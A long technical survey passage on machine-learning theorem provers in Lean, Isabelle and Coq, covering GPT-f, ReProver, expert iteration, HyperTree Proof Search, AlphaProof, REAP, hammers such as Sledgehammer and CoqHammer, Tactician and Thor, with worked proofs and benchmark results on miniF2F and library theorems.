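A version of GPT-f that had been through further training on its own proofs solved this in one line, as Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) report in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. The line is a call to `nlinarith` with the squares of b − a, c − b, a − c and c − a as hints. The last two squares are the same, so one of them is redundant. The hints are enough because the right side minus the left side equals

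½[(b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(a − b)²].

In a triangle, any two sides together are longer than the third, so every term in the sum is a positive number times a square. `nlinarith` searches for such proofs by multiplying known inequalities and adding the results. The model only had to supply the squares of the differences, a common trick for inequalities, whereas a student has to discover the identity. A problem's difficulty for humans is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for a prover with strong tactics.

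### ReProver: looking up premises first

GPT-f takes only the current proof state as input. If a step needs a library theorem, the model has to recall the theorem's name from training. For example, mathlib's theorem `mod_self`, which states that n leaves remainder 0 when divided by n, is useful for proving that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n. The model can't recall a name that never occurred in its training data.

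Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *LeanDojo* with ReProver, a step prover that searches the library before it writes a tactic. One network, the retriever, turns the proof state into a vector, a long list of numbers, as it has already done for every premise in the library. It ranks the premises by the angle between their vectors and that of the proof state, and adds the best matches to the input of a second network, which writes the tactic.

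Two refinements made the retriever more accurate. Mathlib had about 130,000 premises, but a proof can use only those that come earlier in its own file or are in files it imports. Yang and colleagues limited the search to these premises, which cut the number of candidates per theorem to about 33,000 on average. They also trained the retriever to tell the right premise from wrong ones in the same file, because it tended to confuse premises from the same file.

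The tactic generator is deliberately small, with 299 million parameters. It suggests 64 tactics per state, and a best-first search ranks the states by summed log-probability, as in GPT-f. Training took five days on one GPU. Yang and colleagues published the code, data and models, whereas the earlier language-model provers had all depended on private code or data.

Mathlib often has blocks of near-identical theorems, such as two neighbouring facts about quaternions with exactly the same proof, so a model that has seen one can prove the other from memory. Yang and colleagues therefore tested ReProver both on randomly chosen theorems and on a harder set, in which each theorem's library proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. They ran both tests in Lean 3 and Lean 4, with and without retrieval.

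| Test | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 3, random theorems | 51.2% | 47.6% |
| Lean 3, new premises | 26.3% | 23.2% |
| Lean 4, random theorems | 48.6% | 44.5% |
| Lean 4, new premises | 19.9% | 16.2% |

Retrieval raised the score every time, but only by 3 to 4 points. Switching to new premises lowered the score far more, by about half or more. The gain in points from retrieval was no larger with new premises, even though the model has no other way to know their names.

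The likely reason is that the retriever often missed relevant premises. On random theorems, its top ten contained 38.4% of the premises used in the human proof, and on theorems whose proofs used new premises, this fell to 27.6%. The second network has room for only 10 to 15 premises in its input, so in most cases it did not receive the right one. The model without retrieval could still prove some of these theorems because a theorem can have a proof that avoids the new premise.

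On the miniF2F test problems, ReProver scored 26.5% with one attempt, close to the 25.9% that Polu and colleagues reported for a GPT-f model with a value model but no training on competition problems. Yang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, because the systems used different software to interact with Lean. For example, lean-gym, an interface that Polu and colleagues had released, rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs from mathlib because it sometimes confused two theorems with the same short name. Yang and colleagues reduced this figure to 1.4%. The error depended on a theorem's location in the library, so it probably had less effect on miniF2F, whose problems are not in the library.

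Retrieval probably matters less for competition problems than for library theorems. One of ReProver's new miniF2F proofs, which shows that 2²⁰¹⁰ ends in a 4, is a single call to `norm_num` with a basic fact about powers. Even on ProofNet's textbook exercises, where library theorems are more useful, ReProver needed retrieval for only three of the 48 problems it solved, out of 349.

### More than two hard steps

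Zheng and colleagues examined the problems that Lean GPT-f failed to solve and found that, with a few exceptions, it could not manage more than two non-trivial steps of reasoning. A year later, Polu and colleagues put the limit at two or three steps for a model with better pre-training and further training on proofs it had found.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a proof needs an unusual tactic that the model writes 2% of the time. The chance that it appears at least once in 16 samples is 28%. If the proof needs two such tactics in a row, the chance falls to about 8%, and for three it is 2%. The queue makes this worse, because after two tactics with a probability of 0.02 each, the goal has a score of 0.0004, and the search will try almost everything else first. Routine steps lower the score far less, so a long proof can still be within reach.

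A value model was meant to correct the order of the queue, but what it learned from library theorems did not carry over to competition problems. Polu and colleagues trained one on searches for proofs of mathlib theorems and the proofs they found. The score with one attempt rose from 46.7% to 56.3% on mathlib's validation theorems, but only from 28.4% to 28.5% on miniF2F's validation half.

Zheng and colleagues also say that provers commonly fail when they need to invent terms, such as witnesses. GPT-f could produce simple ones. In Metamath, it proved that if n and (n + 1)/2 are natural numbers, then n = 2m + 1 for some natural number m, by proposing (n − 1)/2 for m. This pleased Polu and Sutskever, who had turned to language models to generate new terms. That witness comes from solving the equation for m, but a 2020 AMC problem required a little more. In Lean, the theorem is that ((n + 2)!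 − (n + 1)!)/n! is the square of some natural number, and the model proposed n + 1 before Lean had simplified anything. The expression equals (n + 1)(n + 2) − (n + 1), or (n + 1)².

Polu and colleagues print another proof as an example of several non-trivial steps in a row, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the hypotheses in the printed Lean statement are inconsistent. The original problem has f(x) = Ax + B and g(x) = Bx + A, with A ≠ B, and asks for A + B when f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = B − A. The Lean statement mistakenly gives both formulas for f and none for g. At x = 0, this makes f(0) equal to both B and A, which contradicts A ≠ B, so any conclusion follows. The model's proof uses 0 as a witness, which is simply the value that exposes the contradiction.

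Long proofs usually also need lemmas, and the models were even weaker at these. Polu and colleagues found that the lemmas GPT-f invented were often shallow: they took only a few steps to prove and did not change the structure of the argument much. The training data was part of the problem, since Mathlib consists mostly of general theorems and has very few competition-style exercises. Yang and colleagues add that library proofs also contain only the steps that worked, so a model trained to imitate them does not learn from the failed attempts that led to those steps.

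## Step provers that learn from their own proofs

A prover can produce some of the training examples that the library lacks. Every search produces a record of the goals it proved, the tactics that worked, and the goals it failed to prove. In 2022, Polu and colleagues used these results to improve GPT-f in Lean. Their method, expert iteration, comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

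A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its games get harder as it improves. A prover has no opponent and works from a list of statements. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) explains that when a statement is too hard, there is no obvious way to generate easier ones that lead up to it. Polu and colleagues instead used a large collection of statements of varied difficulty, which did not need to come with proofs. The model would prove the easy ones first, and training on those proofs would help it prove slightly harder ones.

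### Search, keep the successes, retrain

The procedure starts from a base model with 774 million parameters, which had learned from mathlib's human proofs and the extra PACT examples. Each round then has three steps:

1. The current model searches for a proof of every statement in the collection. A search can expand up to 512 goals and samples 8 tactics at each.
2. The program keeps the successful searches, adds them to those from earlier rounds and removes duplicates.
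3. It retrains the base model on this data and on the human tactic steps. The result is the model for the next round.

Every round retrains the original base model, not the model from the round before. Polu and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all rounds was important to keep the process stable, presumably because the model proves the easy theorems again in every round and they would otherwise crowd out the rest. By the end, the model's own searches had produced more than 90% of its training data.

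After retraining, a model may also fail to find a proof that an earlier version found. In *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, a discussion that Bailey (2022) opened on the Lean community's forum, Polu said that some hard theorems were proved only once in the whole process, though the latest model could usually prove them again if it made many attempts. A system can therefore solve a larger share of problems over the course of training than its final model solves.

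### Estimating the length of a proof

GPT-f's original value model predicted whether a search would prove a goal. Polu and colleagues trained theirs to predict how many tactics the proof would take, with the possible answers divided into 11 buckets. Bucket 0 is for goals that the search visited but did not prove, and bucket 1 is for proofs of more than 20 tactics. Buckets 2 to 10 are for shorter proofs, with the shortest in bucket 10.

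The model gives each bucket b a probability p_b, and the value of a goal g is the weighted average of the bucket numbers, scaled so that the shortest proofs score 1:

v(g) = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 10·p₁₀) / 10

(The formula in the paper divides by 11, the number of buckets, but the example beside it only works with 10.) Suppose the model gives a goal a 50% chance of being in bucket 10, a 30% chance of bucket 6 and a 20% chance of bucket 0. Its value is (5 + 1.8 + 0)/10 = 0.68. A goal that is certain to have a proof, but needs more than 20 tactics, scores only 0.1. The search will expand the first goal long before the second, even though the first may have no proof. The estimate thus combines the chance of success with the work required, and it steers the search towards short proofs.

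The labels are imperfect because some goals in bucket 0 have proofs that the search did not find. The new estimate was only slightly better than the old yes-or-no prediction. With one attempt per theorem, it raised the score on mathlib's validation theorems from 55.6% to 56.3%.

### Retraining compared with more searching

Polu and colleagues first ran the procedure on the roughly 25,000 mathlib theorems in the training set. The base model had already been trained on human proofs of all of them, but learning from its own proofs still improved it. After eight more rounds, its score on the validation theorems with one attempt had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%. The number of training theorems with a machine-found proof grew from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average length of these proofs fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0.

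Since each round also involves many more searches, some of the benefit might have come from searching alone. Polu and colleagues therefore ran the same loop without retraining and compared how many validation theorems each version had proved after each round. They also estimated how the version without retraining would have done if it had spent all the computation saved on more searches of those theorems. Expert iteration did better than both and improved faster as computation increased. By the end, the retrained model proved 70.7% of the validation theorems with eight attempts, while the model from before these rounds needed 64 to reach 72.0%.

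A second experiment tested whether learning from proofs of easy statements helps the model prove hard ones. A program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as Cauchy–Schwarz, up to six times. The model received proofs of only 100 other easy inequalities. Without retraining, it proved none of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, however often it tried, but with expert iteration it proved six.

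### From textbook exercises to miniF2F

Mathlib has few competition-style exercises, so Polu and colleagues formalised 327 more statements by hand. They drew 302 from two textbooks on contests such as the AMC and AIME, and 25 from the training part of the MATH dataset. None of the statements were in miniF2F. The model attempted each one eight times per round, alongside the library theorems and the generated inequalities. It eventually proved 100 of the 327, which Polu and colleagues took as a sign that the collection had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

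The full run took about 2,000 days of computing on an A100, a data-centre GPU. These are the scores on miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem:

| Model | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Before the eight rounds | 41.2% | 33.6% |
| After eight rounds on library theorems | 44.1% | 35.2% |
| After eight rounds on the full collection | 47.3% | 36.6% |

On the test half, eight rounds on the full collection added only 3 percentage points, or about seven problems. The inequalities and textbook exercises accounted for less than half of that gain. The gain on the validation half was twice as large, although the model had trained on neither half. Each half has only 244 problems, so some of this difference may be chance.

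With eight attempts, the final model scored 41.2% on the validation half and 34.5% on the test half. OpenAI announced the validation score.

The final model also solved two problems adapted from the IMO that the earlier models had not. One was the 1964 triangle inequality. The other, from 1961, concerns the equations x + y + z = a, x² + y² + z² = b² and xy = z². Contestants had to solve them and find the conditions on a and b under which x, y and z are distinct positive numbers. The miniF2F version supplies the conditions, a > 0 and b² < a² < 3b², and asks only for a proof that they must hold. The hardest part is a² < 3b², which is true because

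3b² − a² = (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)².

The model gave `nlinarith` two of these three squares as hints, and the tactic completed the proof. As with the 1964 problem, the model's contribution was choosing the right squares.

### HyperTree Proof Search

Later in 2022, Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, changed both the search and the way the model learned from it. Best-first search expands one goal at a time and can switch between unfinished proofs. Their HyperTree Proof Search follows all the goals a tactic produces at once, since each needs a proof, and considers a whole candidate proof in each round.

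The following example uses the numbers that Lample and colleagues give in the published version of their paper, with letters for the goals.

1. **Select.** Starting from the theorem, the program picks the most promising tactic, then does the same for every goal that this tactic leaves, until it reaches goals that it has not yet expanded. Here, the first tactic leaves A and B. The tactic chosen for A leaves C and D, and the one chosen for B leaves E. The result is a partial proof tree with C, D and E at its ends.
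2. **Expand.** The language model suggests tactics for C, D and E, and Lean runs them. One tactic closes C, so the value of C is 1. D and E are still open, and the value model gives them chances of 0.1 and 0.4.
3. **Pass the values back.** The value of a goal is the product of the values of the goals below it. A therefore gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, B gets 0.4, and the theorem gets 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

The program records how often it has chosen each tactic and the average resulting value. In the example, it had tried the first tactic once before, with a value of 0.5. The average of 0.5 and 0.04 is 0.27, which is lower than another tactic's 0.3, so the program may well try that other tactic in the next round.

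The choice in the first step also depends on how thoroughly the program has explored each tactic. In Lean and Metamath, the program chooses the tactic with the highest score

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the tactic's average value, P is the probability that the language model gave it, N is the number of visits to the goal, n is the number of times the program has chosen this tactic there, and c is a constant. (The full version also counts selections still in progress, so that parallel searches don't all follow the same path.) Early on, the second term dominates, and the search follows the language model's preferences. As n grows, this term shrinks and the results of the search matter more.

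This method avoids GPT-f's bias against deep proofs. Goals already proved have a value of 1 and don't change the product, so a long proof with one easy goal left scores highly.

### Are the subgoals independent?

A tactic that leaves two goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of being proved has a value of 0.45 under the product rule. This is correct if success on one goal is independent of success on the other, which Lample and colleagues assume "for simplicity".

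The clearest exception is two goals that share a term the proof has yet to fix, such as a witness. Solving one can make the other impossible, so the program keeps them together as a single goal. Goals that stay separate can still be related. If a tactic splits a symmetric problem into the cases x ≤ y and y ≤ x, the same argument will usually settle both, so a prover with a 50% chance of finding it has close to a 50% chance of proving both cases. The product rule gives 25%, and the underestimate gets worse with more cases.

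The rule can also give too high an estimate. A tactic that introduces an intermediate claim creates two goals: proving the claim, and proving the original goal using the claim. If the claim is false, the first goal has no proof, but the second may be very easy, because a false claim can contradict the hypotheses. A value model that can't determine whether the claim is true might give the goals 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.4, even though much of the 0.8 comes from cases in which the first goal has no proof.

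Such errors shrink as the search proceeds, because a proved goal gets a value of exactly 1 and an invalid one gets 0. The 0 can also be wrong, because the program marks a goal as invalid if Lean rejects every tactic the model sampled for it, even though another tactic might have worked. The estimates still helped in a smaller experiment on Metamath, where the prover solved 57.4% of the test theorems with the value model and 52.2% without it.

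### Training while the search runs

In expert iteration, the model stays the same until a whole round of searches has finished. Lample and colleagues used online training, in which searching and training happen at the same time. Some GPUs run searches and send the results to others, which keep updating the model. The searching GPUs fetch the latest version every five minutes. When Lample and colleagues lengthened this interval to one or six hours, the system learned more slowly and ended up proving fewer theorems.

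The choice of training examples also mattered. Lample and colleagues tested this partly in Equations, a small system they had built for proving identities such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh³(x) − 3cosh(x). A model trained on the shortest proofs of all the goals the search had solved scored 78.1%, compared with 40.6% for one trained on every proof found. For Lean, they measured a proof's length by its running time instead of the number of tactics.

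They also trained their value model to predict the average value that the search had assigned to each unproved goal, whereas GPT-f's value model had treated every such goal as a failure. When they went back to counting unproved goals as failures, the score in Equations fell from 78.1% to 63.1%, below the 65.6% they got with no value model.

Online training had its largest effect in Equations. The first model had learned only from randomly generated identities, which were much simpler than the 160 textbook identities in the test. It never proved more than 36% of these, however many attempts it made. After a longer run of online training on the same 160 identities, the model proved 91.3%, including one with a proof of 117 steps. The model could therefore find long proofs when the problems were of one narrow kind and it could train on them.

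### Why 58.6% and 41.0% measure different things

Lample and colleagues reported that their system proved 82.6% of the Metamath validation theorems. This figure counts every theorem that the system proved at least once during training, when it worked on those same theorems without seeing their human proofs. On unseen theorems, it proved 72.4% with 32 attempts, up from 61.2% before online training and compared with 56.2% for the original GPT-f.

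The Lean results need the same care. In this table, every score is for 64 attempts by a finished model, except for the 58.6%.

| Training | Validation half of miniF2F | Test half | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 38.5% | 35.3% | 50 |
| Polu and colleagues' expert iteration | 47.3% | 36.6% | 2,000 |
| Online, library and textbook statements, 1 day | 46.7% | 38.9% | 230 |
| Online, library and textbook statements, 7 days | 47.5% | 40.6% | 1,620 |
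| Online, with miniF2F's validation statements | 58.6% | 41.0% | 1,360 |

In the last row, the system trained on the validation problems. It attempted them repeatedly during training, and each proof it found became training data for later attempts. The 58.6% is the share of problems that any version of the model proved during this process. For the test half, the finished model got 64 attempts at problems it had never seen. The 18-point gap therefore doesn't mean that the test problems are that much harder.

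The 47.5% and 40.6% in the row above are comparable because the system had trained on neither the validation problems nor the test problems. Training on the validation problems raised the validation score by 11 points but the test score by only 0.4, or one problem. They prepared the system for new problems about as well as the textbook exercises did.

Lample and colleagues defend the practice as a sensible test of a different ability. Someone who wants a proof of a particular conjecture has no reason to object if the program trains on that conjecture. But the result can't be used to estimate how well the program would do on a new one.

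The table also separates the effect of self-training from that of the new search. Before any online training, the supervised model with HyperTree Proof Search already solved 35.3% of the test problems, almost as many as Polu and colleagues' final model. Lample and colleagues' model also differed in its training text and in its use of synthetic identities translated into Lean. A week of online training added about 5 percentage points, or 13 problems.

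In November 2022, Meta AI (2022) reported solving 67% of miniF2F, again on the validation half, and ten IMO problems. One of the ten is to prove that a + b is at least 19 for natural numbers a and b such that 7 divides none of a, b and a + b, but 7⁷ divides (a + b)⁷ − a⁷ − b⁷. The model's proof assumes the opposite, which leaves only a finite number of pairs, and has Lean check them. Meta AI notes that this kind of exhaustive check rarely works and is unusual in mathlib, so the model could not copy a familiar proof.

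### AlphaProof

By 2022, a shortage of statements to prove was limiting step provers. Polu and colleagues suggested getting more by machine-translating informal problems, and Lample and colleagues expected that provers would need automatically generated theorems. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2024, used both ideas.

AlphaProof kept the basic design of its predecessors. A language model proposes tactics, a tree search explores them in Lean, and the model trains on the proofs that Lean verifies. The training method comes from AlphaZero. The main change was scale. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, translated about one million informal problems into Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), summarising the AlphaProof paper published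 in *Nature* that November, the training data came to 80 million formal statements. By comparison, Polu and colleagues had 327 handwritten competition statements.

Automatic translation makes mistakes, but a prover can still learn from many of the mistranslated statements. Polu and colleagues' collection included the faulty problem in which both formulas define f, and its proof was valid for the statement as written. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. If a translation error makes a statement false, a proof of its negation is still correct and can go into the training data.

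AlphaProof also trained during the 2024 IMO. It generated variations of the competition problems, searched for proofs of them and trained on the results until it found a full solution. Lample and colleagues similarly trained their prover on the validation problems, but AlphaProof generated many of its practice problems itself. The method suited the aim of solving six particular problems, though it meant that an "attempt" included its own training run.

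People translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. Unlike the provers tested on miniF2F, it had to find the answers as well as prove them. One of the three was the year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours, while the programs took up to three days on some problems.

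Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems, and Nature Asia reports that the *Nature* paper acknowledges limitations on other kinds of difficult problems. According to Aarhus University, a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and a computer checked every proof. Google DeepMind released a paper on this work in May 2026.

### What a small model can do in 2026

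AlphaProof needed training on a scale that few groups could afford. But Polu and colleagues had noticed that, for a fixed amount of computation, many attempts by a small model often solved more problems than a few attempts by a large one. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines a version of AlphaProof's search with a small model of 1.7 billion parameters and a separate network of 8 billion that looks up premises. It solved 79.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts, about twice the share that Lample and colleagues' system solved with 64.

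Reap's value model, like Polu and colleagues', estimates how many more tactics a proof needs. When a tactic leaves several goals, Reap uses only the estimate for the hardest one. If two goals need about 3 and 8 more tactics, the pair counts as 8. Unlike the product rule, this doesn't penalize splitting a problem into similar cases. The drawback is that five equally hard goals count as no harder than one. Reap also returns to goals it has already expanded and samples new tactics, so a goal isn't abandoned because the first few suggestions failed.

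Wang and colleagues trained their model in five stages of search and retraining on about 25,000 competition problems, with larger searches at each stage. This took 60 GPU-days, compared with 1,620 for the week-long run of HyperTree Proof Search, but they started from a much better model. Before any training on its own proofs, their model solved 62.3% of the test problems with 32 attempts. Most of the progress since 2022 therefore came from the starting model, its training examples and improvements in Lean. Self-training added the last 18 points.

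The search itself contributed less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues varied one component at a time and counted how many of the 244 problems the prover solved:

| Version of Reap | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system, up to 8,192 search steps per attempt | 195 |
| Up to 512 search steps | 188 |
| No value estimates | 193 |
| Simpler, rule-based choice of premises | 185 or 165, depending on the rules |

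Raising the search limit sixteenfold added only seven solved problems, and the value model added two. Premises mattered more, although the comparison is a little unfair to the rule-based methods because the prover had learned to work with the neural network's suggestions.

Self-training also had the side effect of shortening proofs. On 151 problems that the model could solve both before and after, the average fell from 21.7 steps to 5.2. Part of this came from better intermediate claims, but the typical tactic also grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean took more than three times as long to run it. Reap's value model counts every tactic as one step, however much work it contains, so training rewarded the model for packing several operations into one command. Wang and colleagues suggest counting running time in future, as Lample and colleagues had already done when selecting Lean proofs for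 training.

Small models can also get such results without tree search. Wang and colleagues list a model with 4 billion parameters that writes whole proofs and solved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems, also with 32 attempts. Reap solved 21 of the 660 problems in a version of PutnamBench, or about 3%.

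## Hammers: passing a goal to external solvers

GPT-f and its successors left much of the routine work to Lean tactics such as `nlinarith` and `norm_num`, each of which handles one kind of problem. A hammer can take any kind of goal because it passes the goal to external solvers, which are stand-alone programs that search for proofs in simpler logics. Isabelle's Sledgehammer, first prototyped in 2006, is the oldest hammer still in use, and most provers of the early 2020s relied on it.

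### Sledgehammer on one goal

*Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Sledgehammer with the classic proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 = a/b for integers a and b with no common factor. Then 2b² = a², so a is even, and a = 2c for some integer c. This gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the choice of a and b. In Isabelle, a person can write these claims in order and call Sledgehammer after each one to find its justification.

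For the third claim, the goal is that a is even, given 2b² = a². Sledgehammer deals with it in four stages.

1. Choose premises. At a typical point in a proof, Isabelle has 30,000 to 50,000 facts available, according to Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Magnushammer*. Sledgehammer keeps a few hundred. One of its filters picks facts that share symbols with the goal, then facts that share symbols with those, and others learn from earlier proofs. Two facts matter here: `even_power`, that aⁿ is even exactly when a is even and n > 0, and `oddE`, that every odd number has the form 2k + 1.
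2. Translate. Isabelle's logic is higher-order, which means that a variable can stand for a function or a property as well as for a number. Most solvers work in first-order logic, where variables stand only for individual objects. This goal is about integers, so the translation loses little. It also adds the opposite of the goal, that a is odd, because the solvers work by looking for a contradiction.
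3. Run the solvers. Jiang and colleagues used the five default ones, E, SPASS, Vampire, Z3 and CVC4. One way to reach a contradiction is as follows. If a is odd, then a² is odd by `even_power`, so a² = 2k + 1 for some k by `oddE`. But a² = 2b², and no integers satisfy 2b² = 2k + 1.
4. Rebuild the proof. Isabelle does not trust the solvers, so Sledgehammer takes only the names of the facts they used and gives these to one of Isabelle's own proof methods. The finished step is `by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)`. The method `smt` has Z3 solve the goal again from these two facts and replays the argument through Isabelle's kernel.

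The external proof thus serves mainly to pick the two useful facts out of tens of thousands.

Every stage can fail. If the filter leaves out a fact that the proof needs, the solvers can't find the proof, but too many facts would overwhelm them. The translation can lose information about types or functions that the proof depends on. The solvers may run out of time, and Mikuła and colleagues cite a 2010 evaluation by Böhme and Nipkow in which the returns from extra time diminished quickly. Finally, Isabelle's methods may be unable to repeat a proof that a solver has found, which leaves the user without a proof that the kernel will accept.

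### Induction, witnesses and arithmetic

Hammers work best when a goal follows from a few known facts. *Hammer for Coq* (Czajka and Kaliszyk, 2018) reports that the most advanced hammers prove 40 to 50% of the theorems in various formal libraries, and more than 70% of the smaller goals inside proofs. Hammers are less suited to competition problems. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sledgehammer solved only 10.4% of the miniF2F test problems with a limit of two minutes each.

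Induction is one obstacle. To prove something by induction, one has to choose the property P(n) to prove, which sometimes has to be stronger than the original claim. The principle of induction is a statement about every property P, but first-order logic has no variables for properties. A translation can get around this by treating properties as objects, but the solver still has to construct the right one. Some solvers, including Vampire, now have special rules for induction, but they too need a suitable property.

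Solvers have a similar difficulty with witnesses that must be invented, because they find values for variables largely by matching formulas against each other. Matching is enough to find the number c with a = 2c in the proof about √2, because the definition of an even number supplies it. In the Putnam problem about ab = xy + xz + yz + 1, the witnesses are 1, a − 1 and b − 1. No premise has the right form to suggest them, so a solver would have to try out expressions and do the algebra for each.

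Arithmetic is also hard for some solvers. E and SPASS have no built-in arithmetic, so they have to work out even a simple sum by rewriting it with facts from the library. Z3 and CVC4 have special procedures for arithmetic. These work well on linear problems, but products of unknowns, which are common in olympiad inequalities, are much harder. A long calculation can use up the time limit even when every step is routine.

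A stronger baseline in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* tries 11 of Isabelle's standard tactics for up to 10 seconds each before calling Sledgehammer: `auto`, `simp`, `blast`, `fastforce`, `force`, `eval`, `presburger`, `sos`, `arith`, `linarith`, and `auto` with extra rules for fractions. Several of these are for arithmetic. For example, `eval` carries out calculations, `presburger` handles linear statements about integers, and `sos` proves inequalities using sums of squares. Adding these tactics doubled the score to 20.9%, or 51 of the 244 problems. The fixed list of Lean tactics that Zheng and colleagues tested had solved 44, so standard tools could solve about a fifth of the test half in both proof assistants without a language model.

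### CoqHammer

Until the late 2010s, the available hammers were for proof assistants with fairly simple logics. Czajka and Kaliszyk built the first complete hammer for Coq, whose logic is further from the logics the solvers use.

In Coq, a type can depend on a value. For example, lists of length n have a different type for each n. Proofs are objects too, and a statement is the type of its proofs. First-order logic has no counterpart to these features, so CoqHammer turns propositions into first-order formulas and other types into ordinary objects. "x is a natural number" becomes a relation between x and the type of natural numbers. The solver then has to process extra formulas for type information that Coq handles automatically. Coq also treats two expressions as the same if one computes to the other, so it accepts that 0 + n is n without a proof, whereas a solver needs the definition of addition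 as a premise.

CoqHammer's translation isn't fully sound, because it drops the levels into which Coq arranges its types. Those levels rule out paradoxes like the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Without them, a solver could in principle derive a contradiction and use it to "prove" anything. Czajka and Kaliszyk consider this harmless in practice because the solvers are too weak to exploit it, and CoqHammer leaves out the theorems about paradoxes in Coq's library. Coq's kernel would reject a false proof in any case.

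Rebuilding the proof is the harder part, and *General Automation in Coq through Modular Transformations* (2021) identifies it as CoqHammer's main limitation. The solvers prove the encoded goal, but Coq needs a proof of the original one. Converting one into the other would require proving the encoding correct, which is very difficult for an encoding this complex. CoqHammer instead takes the premises used in the solver's proof and searches for a new proof inside Coq. The solvers also argue by contradiction, and such arguments may not carry over because Coq's logic is constructive by default.

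Despite these difficulties, CoqHammer proved 40.8% of the theorems in Coq's standard library, taking about 40 seconds each on a machine with eight processors. For each theorem, it could use only earlier ones. In one typical success, the goal was to show that if x is in one of several lists, or equal to a certain element, then x is in the list that joins them all. None of Coq's standard tactics could prove this, but E did so almost instantly with six facts from the library.

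Czajka and Kaliszyk describe CoqHammer's success rate as comparable to those of hammers for simpler logics, though the libraries differ. Its weaknesses are also similar. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) reports that CoqHammer struggles with induction, deep case analysis and long chains of steps, but can prove many of the smaller goals that remain after a problem has been split up for it.

### Tactician: copying what worked before

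Coq users also had Tactician, which avoids translation and reconstruction because it doesn't call external solvers. It records every tactic in earlier proofs with the proof state where it was used. For a new proof state, it looks up the most similar recorded states and tries the tactics recorded with them.

Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers (2020), in *Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant*, measure the similarity of two states by comparing their features, which are the symbols and pairs of adjacent symbols in each state. For (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), the features include "plus", "x" and the pair "plus, x". The similarity is the number of features the states share divided by the number that occur in either. If one state has 8 features, another has 10 and they share 6, there are 12 different features in total, so the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. A weighted version counts rare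 features more heavily.

The tactic from the most similar state is often wrong, so Tactician also searches. It applies a suggested tactic, looks up suggestions for the resulting state, and repeats. At every level, it explores one step deeper below its best suggestion than below the next best.

*The Tactician (extended version)* (2020), by the same researchers, gives an example that starts from an empty file. A user defines lists and proves by hand, using induction, that joining the empty list to the end of a list changes nothing. Tactician can then prove without help that (A ++ B) ++ C = A ++ (B ++ C), where ++ joins two lists. This theorem also needs induction, which is difficult for hammers. Tactician can apply induction without analyzing why it is appropriate, because it has a record of a similar goal where induction worked.

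For Tactician, speed mattered more than finding the closest match. With 40 seconds per theorem, its best version proved 34.0% of the 10,416 theorems in Coq's standard library, using an approximate lookup that sometimes missed good tactics but could make about a thousand predictions per second. An exact search through all the recorded tactics proved only 29.9%. Limiting the exact search to the latest 1,000 tactics raised this to 32.0%, partly because recently used tactics are likely to be useful again. All the versions together proved 39.3%.

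Tactician and CoqHammer often succeeded on different theorems. Blaauwbroek and colleagues compared them on 8,231 theorems found in both versions of the library used for testing. CoqHammer proved 3,534 and Tactician 3,240. At least one of them proved 4,666 (56.7%), so Tactician proved 1,132 theorems that CoqHammer missed.

Copying works only if the right tactic is in the record. In Blaauwbroek and colleagues' tests, it was missing for 23% of proof states. It is likely to be missing more often for competition problems, because a tactic often has to contain an expression made up for that problem.

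### Thor: learning when to call the hammer

A language model can propose new expressions and decide when to use induction, but it is bad at recalling premises. Among the steps that Jiang and colleagues' model proposed in Isabelle, 28.2% of those without premises advanced the proof, compared with 1.9% of those that needed premises. Their prover, Thor, leaves premise selection to Sledgehammer and the rest of the proof to the model.

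The model learns when to call the hammer from modified training data. To create this data, the hammer is run on every proof state in the library. Where it succeeds, a special marker that means "call the hammer" replaces the human's step. Otherwise, the step stays as it was. In the proof about √2, the model would originally have learned to write `by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)` after the claim that a is even. With the new data, it learns to write only the marker, so it doesn't have to remember the names of the two facts.

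Running Sledgehammer on a whole Isabelle library takes thousands of hours of computing. A program can more quickly find the steps that Sledgehammer produced by searching for the proof methods `metis`, `meson` and `smt`, which rarely appear in other steps.

Thor is otherwise a step prover like GPT-f, with a 700-million-parameter model. Whenever the model writes the marker, Thor runs Sledgehammer for up to 30 seconds. Jiang and colleagues tested Thor on miniF2F and on 3,000 theorems from PISA, a dataset drawn mostly from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs.

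| Method | Library theorems (PISA) | miniF2F test half |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Solved by at least one of these | 48.8% | 27.5% |
| Thor | 57.0% | 29.9% |

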